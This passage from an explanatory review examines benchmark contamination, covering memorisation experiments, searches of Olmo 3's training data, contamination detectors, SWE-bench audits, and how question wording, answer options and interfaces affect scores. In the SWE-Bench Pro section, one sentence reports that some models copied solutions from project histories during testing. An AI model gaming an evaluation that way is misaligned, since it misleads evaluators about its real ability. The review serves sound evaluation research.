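The gain also depended on when the model saw the copies. In one German-to-English experiment with 100 copies of each item, early exposure initially raised the score by about 70 points, of which about 40 remained after roughly 100,000 more training steps. Spreading the copies evenly over training usually produced the largest final gain. This is worrying because developers normally shuffle their data, which tends to spread copies out.

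The models also needed some grasp of a language before overlap could help. The researchers left Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese out of the training data, then added test items in these languages. Even after 100 copies, the larger model's scores stayed below 2. A more capable model may therefore also be better at retaining what it sees, which makes memory and ability hard to separate completely. The same overlap could then exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one. The study covers only two model sizes, each with one random starting point and one data order, so it can't show whether the trend continues in much larger models.

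### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Most companies keep their training data secret, but Olmo 3's is public, so Spiesberger and colleagues could look for overlap directly. They searched a 1% sample of the text from its initial training and all the data from its later training stages, where developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each test item in two coding benchmarks, they took candidates from the closest 0.1% of training texts, and a language model judged whether each was a semantic duplicate. Under the judge's broad definition, a training example counted if it posed the same task or a more general one, or if it supplied the key insight. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the first accepted.

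Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The paper treats these figures as lower bounds, because the search covered little of the initial training data and the judge missed some duplicates that the researchers had labelled by hand. But the figures could also be too high. The search examined up to 100 candidates per item in each training dataset, and even a 1% false-positive rate would flag at least one of 100 unrelated texts 63% of the time. The recheck should have removed many such errors. MBPP's figure is more reliable than CodeForces's, because the closest match was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP problems, compared with 28% of CodeForces problems.

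It would be difficult to teach a model to program without including duplicates of MBPP items, because exercises such as flattening a nested list could appear in any introductory course. Finding duplicates of every item is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the training data than it sounds, but it does mean that MBPP can't test whether a model solves unfamiliar problems.

The search also found exact duplicates. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. At least 49.5% of its puzzles appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's final training stage, including 70% or more of the puzzles on grids of 4×4 and larger. Olmo's developers have since corrected the error.

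The overlap seems to have raised Olmo 3's published score only modestly. The model scored 18% after the first of its later training stages, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the final one. The researchers found no duplicates in the second stage's data. Spiesberger and colleagues think that direct training on the puzzles probably caused the last increase of 4.5 points, though other material in the final stage could also have contributed. The model cannot have recalled the answers to all the puzzles it had trained on, because it would then have scored at least 49.5%.

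### Training on half a benchmark

To see how far the gains extend, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 further on exact or semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR, the third of the split benchmarks, tests reasoning about long stories. The researchers used only its 250 murder mysteries. Each is built from a logical outline, so a semantic duplicate could keep the outline and tell a new story. Scores are percentages.

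| Benchmark | Duplicates in training | Before | Trained half | Unseen half | Related benchmark, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic (new story) | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic (paraphrase) | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
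| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic (new code) | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Olmo 3 trained on some of the mysteries in MuSR, using worked solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. It then did as well on MuSR mysteries it had never seen as on those it had trained on, so memory of particular stories explains almost none of its improvement. The gains were larger when a better model wrote the solutions, which suggests that Olmo 3 learned something about how to work through such mysteries.

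Training on exact copies of MBPP items raised the score on the trained half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, as exact recall predicts. With semantic duplicates, the score rose by 7.2 points on the unseen half and by 11.7 on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. That looks like wider learning, but the samples are small. If we treat the scores as independent, the rise on the unseen half is about 1.5 standard errors and the rise on HumanEval is a little over two.

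The finding of little transfer to related benchmarks therefore rests on MuSR and ZebraLogic, and the related benchmark was a weak check for both. MuSR's was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. The puzzles are so hard for the model that a moderate improvement in reasoning might not raise its score. ZebraLogic's was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. ZebraLogic's "unseen" half was also not fully unseen, because Olmo 3's training data already contained duplicates of some of its puzzles.

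The researchers also trained the model on texts that were close to the test items but not duplicates, and scores did not improve. They conclude that a similar topic is not enough to raise scores. The comparison is fair for MBPP but less informative for MuSR, because a manual check of the closest texts in the corpus found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery.

Another experiment used a more realistic amount of overlap. From their search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR, mixing four new versions of each of 125 mysteries into a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, all three models did better on unseen mysteries than the same models trained without the duplicates.

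| Model | Gain on trained mysteries | Gain on unseen mysteries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The results for the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are more convincing than those for Olmo 3, which showed no gain on unseen mysteries after five passes. Part of Olmo 3's later gain arose because the version without duplicates got worse. Murder mysteries also made up 5% of the training set, which is a high share for this benchmark. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, whereas beginners' Python exercises are common in training data.

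### Detecting overlap from text

Evaluators usually can't retrain a model, so they rely on indirect signs. When the training data are public, the standard method is an n-gram search, which checks the data for runs of n consecutive words or tokens from a test item. Kocyigit and colleagues, for example, looked for matching runs of eight tokens and discarded an item if the longest match covered more than 70% of its source or its translation.

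An n-gram search can't find reworded content. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the filters described in several companies' model reports, and some standard alternatives, on the semantic duplicates they had confirmed. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

A match between a benchmark and the training data can also mislead, because benchmarks often borrow text from public sources. Language-inference benchmarks test whether a model can tell if a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, searched the training data of an earlier Olmo model for text from two such benchmarks. They found 72% of the premises from the first round of ANLI, which uses passages from Wikipedia, but only 1–4% of the long hypotheses.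 The model had probably been trained on the Wikipedia passages but not on the benchmark questions.

Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. An older approach treats a text as familiar if the model finds its words unusually predictable, but ordinary prose is predictable as well. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, instead measure how the probabilities change when the model first reads another item from the same dataset. For each item x, their method, CoDeC, calculates

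Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone

If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually helps by showing the style and format, so Δ is positive. If the model has trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little and can disrupt a memorized sequence, so Δ is often negative. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items with a negative Δ.

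In tests on models with known training data, a randomly chosen training dataset had a higher CoDeC score than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 76%, 79% and 90% for three older methods. However, some unseen datasets scored as high as 60%, because they resembled the training data or their items were too varied for one to help the model with another. Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating scores above 80% as a warning and comparing several models on the same dataset.

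Even a very high CoDeC score does not prove that a model trained on the benchmark. When the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, its CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions that it had not seen. CoDeC measures a model's familiarity with a kind of item, but does not distinguish recall of exact questions from transfer between questions in the same benchmark. It also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

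### Detecting overlap from answers

When neither the training data nor the model's probabilities are available, an evaluator can test for memorization by asking the model to fill in part of a test item. This can produce false alarms, because the model can sometimes find the answer in the rest of the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word from each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. On two-sentence items it was right 43–70% of the time, but the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%.

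Rewording the test items is a weak check for training overlap, because a model that trained on semantic duplicates may do just as well on the new wording. Newly written items rule out exact recall, but if they closely follow the original style, the model can still benefit from having trained on similar items from the benchmark.

In 2024 Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev proposed ConStat, which defines contamination by its effect on performance, without examining the training data. A model counts as contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its results on a reference test would predict, given how other models score on both. Which gains count depends on the reference test. Reworded items reveal reliance on the exact text, new items from the same source reveal reliance on particular problems, and a different benchmark for the same skill also reveals gains that carry over to new items in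 the original benchmark but not to other tests of the skill.

### Medical questions that models can reconstruct

Medical exam questions are useful for testing recall because many have been online for years. In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the answer options for 2,576 questions and asked them to write each question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction tested the same thing as the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3% to 26.8%, and the models that reconstructed more questions also tended to answer more questions correctly.

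On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others, a gap of 7.4 points. When the researchers withheld the options and asked for a written answer, the scores were 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points.

Even if recall caused the whole gap, the formula for partial overlap implies that it would add only roughly 2 points to a multiple-choice score and 4 points to a score without options, because at most about 27% of the questions are involved. By comparison, withholding the options lowered the average score by 31 points. The gap is larger without options partly because multiple-choice scores were near the ceiling, which left less room for a difference. In both formats, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high on reconstructable questions as on the others.

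Recall may have caused little of the gap. Easy questions are also easier to infer from their options. To account for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared models on the same question and tested whether those that could reconstruct it were more likely to answer it correctly. The association almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no association; p = 0.43).

Two further checks found little sign of memorized text. Raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and textbook knowledge. None contained a distinctive detail of the original, but the prompt had asked for short questions without invented details, so such evidence was unlikely to appear. The researchers also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked them to continue. Naming the source dataset did not bring the continuations closer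 to the real text overall.

These checks make word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation for most of the scores. They don't rule out semantic duplicates, because a model that learned the same medical fact from a reworded practice question might be unable to reproduce the original.

### Language tests with words removed

Models can often answer language-inference questions with all the nouns deleted, even when people can't. A model may recognize the item from its training data, or the remaining words may give the answer away. In MNLI, a widely used benchmark of this kind, hypotheses with "not" or "never" are often contradictions because of how people wrote them. ANLI was designed to avoid such cues.

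Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models and several smaller ones trained for natural language inference. When nouns were removed from the test items, every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. For the four models they could run themselves, they checked whether removing or reordering words hurt performance less on items whose premises appeared in the Olmo training data. They found a statistically clear difference in seven of 80 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about four, and the seven were not all in the same direction. Too few hypotheses appeared in the training data for a useful comparison.

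The researchers then built a set of 368 new items. Two language models that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses for 316 of them, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 without its usual cues. The other 52 items paired sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles. With nouns removed, all eight tested models again kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the items without cues (37–57%). When the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", the difference reversed in all seven models tested this way. Since no model could have seen these items, exact recall can't explain the pattern.

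Transfer within the benchmark could still raise the score. A model might have learned to associate "not" with contradiction from other MNLI items in its training data, and that habit would also help it on the fresh items. The study also tests whether models can still answer familiar items after the items are damaged, not whether exposure raises the score on intact ones. The language models did score 93–98% on intact new items without the usual cues, which is some evidence of general ability, though these items were fairly easy.

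### Chess positions graded by novelty

Researchers can grade chess positions by novelty without seeing a model's training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models three kinds of positions, 500 of each. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Intermediate positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the most unusual positions, the researchers placed pieces on the board at random, subject to a few rules.

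The models proposed far more illegal moves as the positions became stranger, although the rules stayed the same.

| Model, with little or no reasoning | Familiar | Intermediate | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

This is fairly strong evidence that the models relied on familiar patterns, since a player who has learned how a bishop moves should be able to move it on any board. But the comparison doesn't isolate overlap, because the three kinds of position also differ in the number and arrangement of pieces, and finding a legal move may be harder on a random board. Some of Claude's errors were also in notation. The program could not interpret 14.4% of its answers and counted them as illegal. These answers made up nearly half of its illegal moves. But the researchers found the same general pattern when they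 scored the moves in a second notation.

Reasoning before answering helped considerably. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. When GPT-5 used moderate instead of minimal reasoning, its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, to 12 centipawns, and by 65% in random ones, to 299. The researchers emphasize that the loss in random positions went from about 16 times the loss in familiar ones to 25 times, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they already know. But the absolute improvement was much larger in random positions, at roughly 550 centipawns compared with 40. Recall of past games can't explain that improvement, because hardly any of the random positions could have arisen in a game. All the models in the study are well behind the best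 available in December 2026, so its error rates are not current.

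## Training overlap in the SWE-bench coding tests

SWE-bench tasks come from public records that also contain the answers. Someone reports a bug in an open-source program on GitHub, a website where developers share code. A developer submits a change, called a pull request, that fixes the bug and adds tests to check the fix. In the benchmark, the model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. It has to write its own fix without seeing the human one (the "gold patch") or the tests.

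The hidden tests then grade the model's fix, which must repair the bug without breaking anything else. The original SWE-bench (2023) drew its tasks from 12 Python projects, and many of them were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this history.

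Developers train coding models on this kind of project, so the training data may include the fix, whether in the pull request, the release notes or a later version of the code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. The Stack v2 contained over 85% of the projects that the benchmarks draw on, and more than half of the fixes were still present in the projects' code. A model can therefore have been trained on the answer even if its developer excluded the benchmark itself.

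### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. It had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of these, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and an estimate that Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2"; the correct version is 4.1.

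To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to vary its approach. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

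All three models reproduced something specific:

- GPT-5.2, given a task ID and part of a sentence about a Django login bug, wrote the exact condition that the fix had added and placed it in the right method.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix for a bug in Django's username rules, including the line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted four lines of code with the comment above them.

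The Opus example is weaker evidence than the other two. The fix deleted the lines that Opus quoted, so those lines were in earlier public versions of Astropy and in the code given to any model attempting the task. Quoting them shows that Opus remembered Astropy's code, but not that it remembered the fix.

OpenAI did not say how many tasks produced strong evidence, so the audit shows that overlap exists but does not measure its effect on scores. Some apparent recall is good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it. A model that remembers part of a fix may still fail the task. In *SaltBench* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote lines of the real fix on two tasks before it had read anything containing them, and it solved neither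 task.

### When a test requires an unstated detail

OpenAI also checked whether the hidden tests were fair. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard to solve, and faulty tests can make a task hard to solve. The review also does not show that the other 362 tasks are sound.

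In 49 of the tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In 26 other tasks, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't mention. The pull request behind one mathematics task fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

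Training overlap matters most on tasks whose tests require details that nobody could infer, because memory helps most where the model would otherwise have failed. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 50 of the 500 tasks. If those 50 tasks are fair and it would have solved 90% of them anyway, memory adds at most one point to its total score. If their tests require details that nobody could infer, it would have solved almost none of them, and memory can add up to ten points. On such tasks, a programmer who remembers the pull request could pass where a stronger one who has never seen the project would fail.

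Later scores fit this account. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the model must have passed at least about 60 of the 82, even if it solved every other task. Memorization is an obvious explanation, but some of these tasks may have been solvable without it. The reviewers called them "extremely difficult or impossible", and a good model might guess a conventional function name. It might also know `edit_only` from Django's documentation, which is useful knowledge for a working Django developer but still gives away part of the answer.

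Faulty tests can also raise scores by letting bad fixes through. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. With these tests, one agent based on Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 77.4% to 65.4%, and another dropped from 74.2% to 56.8%. If the added tests are fair, the weaker tests had inflated these scores by about 12 and 17 points, which could happen without the models having memorized any fixes.

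### The move to SWE-Bench Pro and back

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce overlap by taking public tasks only from projects with "copyleft" licenses, whose legal conditions may discourage companies from training on them. They also bought code from startups and kept it private. For each task, they wrote out the requirements and, where relevant, the names the tests expected, which should have prevented failures like the one over `get_annotation`. When OpenAI ran its probe on Pro, it found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

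The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Ganhotra (2026) dates the article to July 2026 in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, these percentages are shares of the whole public set, with every unflagged task counted as sound. They are therefore too low if the filter missed any broken tasks.

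The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a familiar fault in one task, whose instructions ask for one space but whose hidden test expects two. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so a pass would be more suspicious than a failure. The engineers also found that weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

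OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of the broken tasks and did not report new evidence of overlap. But Ganhotra notes that in April 2026 OpenAI had marked GPT-5.5's Pro score on the model's launch page with a warning about "evidence of memorization". Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro in June because some models were copying solutions from project histories during the test.

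### The gap between Verified and Pro scores

Models score much lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but the gap does not measure how much of the Verified score comes from memory, because the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public set) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Languages | Python | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript |
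| Size of the human fix | One or two lines in 161 tasks | At least 10 lines; average 107 lines in 4.1 files |
| Task description | Original bug report | Rewritten report with added requirements |
| Known broken tasks | At least 16% | About 30% |

Most of these differences would lower the Pro score of a model that had not been trained on either benchmark. The harness also affects the score. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scores 50.5% with one harness and 54.7% with another, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. If the scores for the two benchmarks come from different sources, the gap between them can therefore include several percentage points unrelated to the tasks.

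The gap between Verified and Pro scores also follows an odd pattern for a measure of memorization. The scores below are from Anthropic's reports on its own models. The last column is the odds of success on Verified divided by the odds on Pro.

| Model | Verified | Pro | Gap | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 points | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 points | 3.5 |
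| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 points | 4.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 points | 5.2 |

Opus 4.6 would be the model that relies most on memory if the gap is measured in percentage points, but Mythos 5 would be if it is measured on the odds scale. The gap in points may be narrowing only because Verified scores are nearing their maximum.

### A paired test for SWE-bench

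A paired test would use one harness to compare a model's results on old SWE-bench Verified tasks with its results on new tasks from the same 12 projects, built from bugs that developers fixed after the model's training ended. Reviewers would first have to remove tasks with faulty tests from both sets. Each pair should then match in the kind of bug, the size of the fix and the time an engineer needs. If the model did better on the old tasks, training overlap would be the leading explanation. Evaluators would have to time human engineers to check that the two sets are equally hard, because models whose training ended before the Verified fixes solve too few tasks to show whether one set is harder.

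*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the Verified tasks but disguised the code. The researchers reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions throughout the project, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the same tests could grade the result.

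All four models did worse on the disguised tasks. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. Rewording the bug report alone made almost no difference, but renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

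The disguise might have lowered scores simply by making the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model scored 17.27% with and without it. This suggests that the disguise didn't add difficulty, but the evidence is weak because 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, which random variation could easily offset.

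Part of the drop probably reflects ordinary familiarity with Django rather than remembered fixes, since a human Django developer would also slow down if every name changed. In one case, the agent took 37 actions on the original code and 217 on the disguised version, but submitted the same fix both times. The experiment could also miss some remembered fixes, because a model might still recognize a famous bug under new names.

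### Audit trails and second scores

Ganhotra proposed in November 2026 that every published coding leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would include how reviewers checked the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluators did about leakage, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would publish a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same rules for companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. He notes that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so other evaluators can't simply leave out the broken ones.

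Anthropic has tried something close to the second score. For Claude Mythos Preview, it had a Claude model compare every submitted fix with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the fix came from memory. It then dropped any task on which a fix from any of the compared models looked suspicious. At its main threshold, this removed 8–15% of each SWE-bench benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Memory therefore seems to explain little of the improvement between the two models, which was 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro. The result is weaker evidence of how far memory raised each model's own score, because a fix can depend on one remembered name, such as `edit_only`, and otherwise look original.

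Wu and colleagues defined the cleaner subset without looking at the submitted fixes. They removed a task if the model seemed to have been trained on the project's code and the fix was still in that code at the model's training cutoff. On Verified tasks that take a person one to four hours, the ten leading entries lost more than 20% of their original success rate. The drop shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for models from 2025, which they attribute to better generalization. But developers later replaced or removed the fixes for most of the remaining tasks, and these tasks could be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

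A second score is thus easiest to interpret when the developer also reports how difficult the two subsets are. Publishing the audit trail is also risky, because a public list of the details that hidden tests require could end up in the next model's training data. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a November 2026 benchmark, partly avoids this problem by using newly written tasks and keeping 76 of its 100 private. It also compares the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets to catch accidental duplicates.

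## How familiar wording, screens and harnesses affect a score

Models fixed fewer bugs when Chen and colleagues gave a software project unfamiliar names, although the bugs were the same. A test's interface can similarly affect its scores. Every benchmark sets the wording of its questions and the form of the answers. If the model has to operate a website, the benchmark also sets what the model sees and how it can act. On longer tasks, the harness is also part of the interface.

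### Rewording the question

The simplest check is to reword the questions. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had one model reword 599 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a benchmark of grade-school science, without changing the answer options. A model from a different family then answered both versions. Mistral-7B's score on the easier questions fell from 84% to 74%. Scores fell by 6 or 7 points in the other three comparisons, which also covered harder questions and a second small model.

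Faulty rewordings may explain part of these drops. The automatic checks tested little more than whether the new text was long enough and differed from the original, and manual inspection found that some rewordings added or lost information.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a far larger effect in *The Wording Effect*. They sampled 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and generated about 20 rewordings per problem. Some were more polite, while others renamed things, addressed a chef or an artist, or reorganized the text. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

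The 38% is the share of problems that Phi-4 got right in all 20 versions, not its score after rewording. A model that gets each version right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. The paper also finds that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, largely because a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points.

Another model checked that each rewording kept the correct answer, but nobody compared its judgments with those of humans. In the paper's main example, Phi-4 correctly adds up the thickness of four books, then replies to a reworded version that it lacks the information. The paper prints only part of that version, and that part contains none of the measurements, so Phi-4 may have failed because the rewording left them out. When Thakur and colleagues used different models to write, check and grade the rewordings,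 the average share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one wording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%.

Rewording a benchmark seems to affect models' scores more than their rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing changed models' accuracy but mostly preserved their ranking.

### Removing the answer options

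Removing the answer options usually has a larger effect than rewording. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed them from the science questions in GPQA Diamond and had a panel of models grade the written answers. The average score of 11 models fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's from 91% to 77%. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered 86.9% of 150 news questions correctly with options and about 71% without. Scores fell by 31 points on the medical questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested.

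A model can work out the wrong answer and still get a multiple-choice question right. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with answers that the models had to compute by writing code. On problems where the computed value was far off, the models often gave the same wrong value in their multiple-choice replies and then picked the nearest option. Some replies stated that the value was not among the options.

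Answering without options is not always harder, though. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on six clinical cases, with and without options, keeping the patient, image and question the same. In 16 of the 42 pairs of verdicts, the system passed in only one format, ten times without options and six times with them. Six of those ten came from a single case about the neck, which all seven systems passed without options but only one passed with them, so the study is too small to show which format is harder overall.

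Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found a way to measure how much models gain by ruling out wrong options. They take several questions about the same passage, put all the options into one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. A wrong option for one question now sits beside plausible answers to the others. With five questions and four options each, the chance of guessing all five answers falls from about 1 in 1,000 to

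1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 1 in 1.9 million

A model that recognizes the right answer should score the same as before, as long as no other option also answers the question. Eltahir and colleagues call any drop the "elimination credit". On QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 70.4% to 46.7%.

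The longer list could have confused the weaker models. To test this, the researchers kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages. Every text model then scored at least as high as on the ordinary multiple-choice version, so the plausible wrong options caused the drop. Ruling out options therefore explains a good part of the weaker models' scores on QuALITY but very little of the strongest model's. The models answered with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped them recognize more answers.

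The answer format also affects whether a model reports that no answer fits. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers to some questions from the combined list and told the models that they could reply "none". Qwen3-32B still picked an answer for 99% of these questions. When the researchers asked the same questions separately and printed "none of these" among the options, the model picked a wrong answer for 52%. The layout changed as well as the wording, so the printed option may not account for the whole drop.

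### Web pages as text and as pixels

A model that operates a website can receive the page in several forms. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested these forms in August 2026 with 2,910 short tasks, such as filtering one of three similar tables by payment status and currency. People average 2.7 steps per task. A program checks whether the page ends up in the right state.

Three versions of the test use the same harness:

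- Structured text: the model receives a screenshot and a text description of the page's elements, and chooses an element by its ID.
- Numbered marks: the model receives a screenshot with a number on each element it can use, and chooses an element by its ID.
- Pixels: the model receives only the screenshot and has to give the coordinates of each click.

| Model | Structured text | Numbered marks | Pixels |
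| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with structured text but 35 points lower with pixels. The 95% confidence interval extends less than 2 points either side of each score, so chance cannot explain the reversal. Someone who tested only with structured text would badly misjudge how the two models compare on a program that provides only a screen.

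The version with numbered marks helps to locate each model's weakness. GPT-5 mini lost only 4.6 points when the text description was removed, but another 29.6 when the marks were removed too and it had to give coordinates. It could apparently read the page but had trouble giving accurate coordinates. Qwen3-VL lost 22.6 points without the text description and only 3.9 more without the marks, so it seems to have relied on the text. The marks don't fully separate the two weaknesses, because they also show which elements a model can use.

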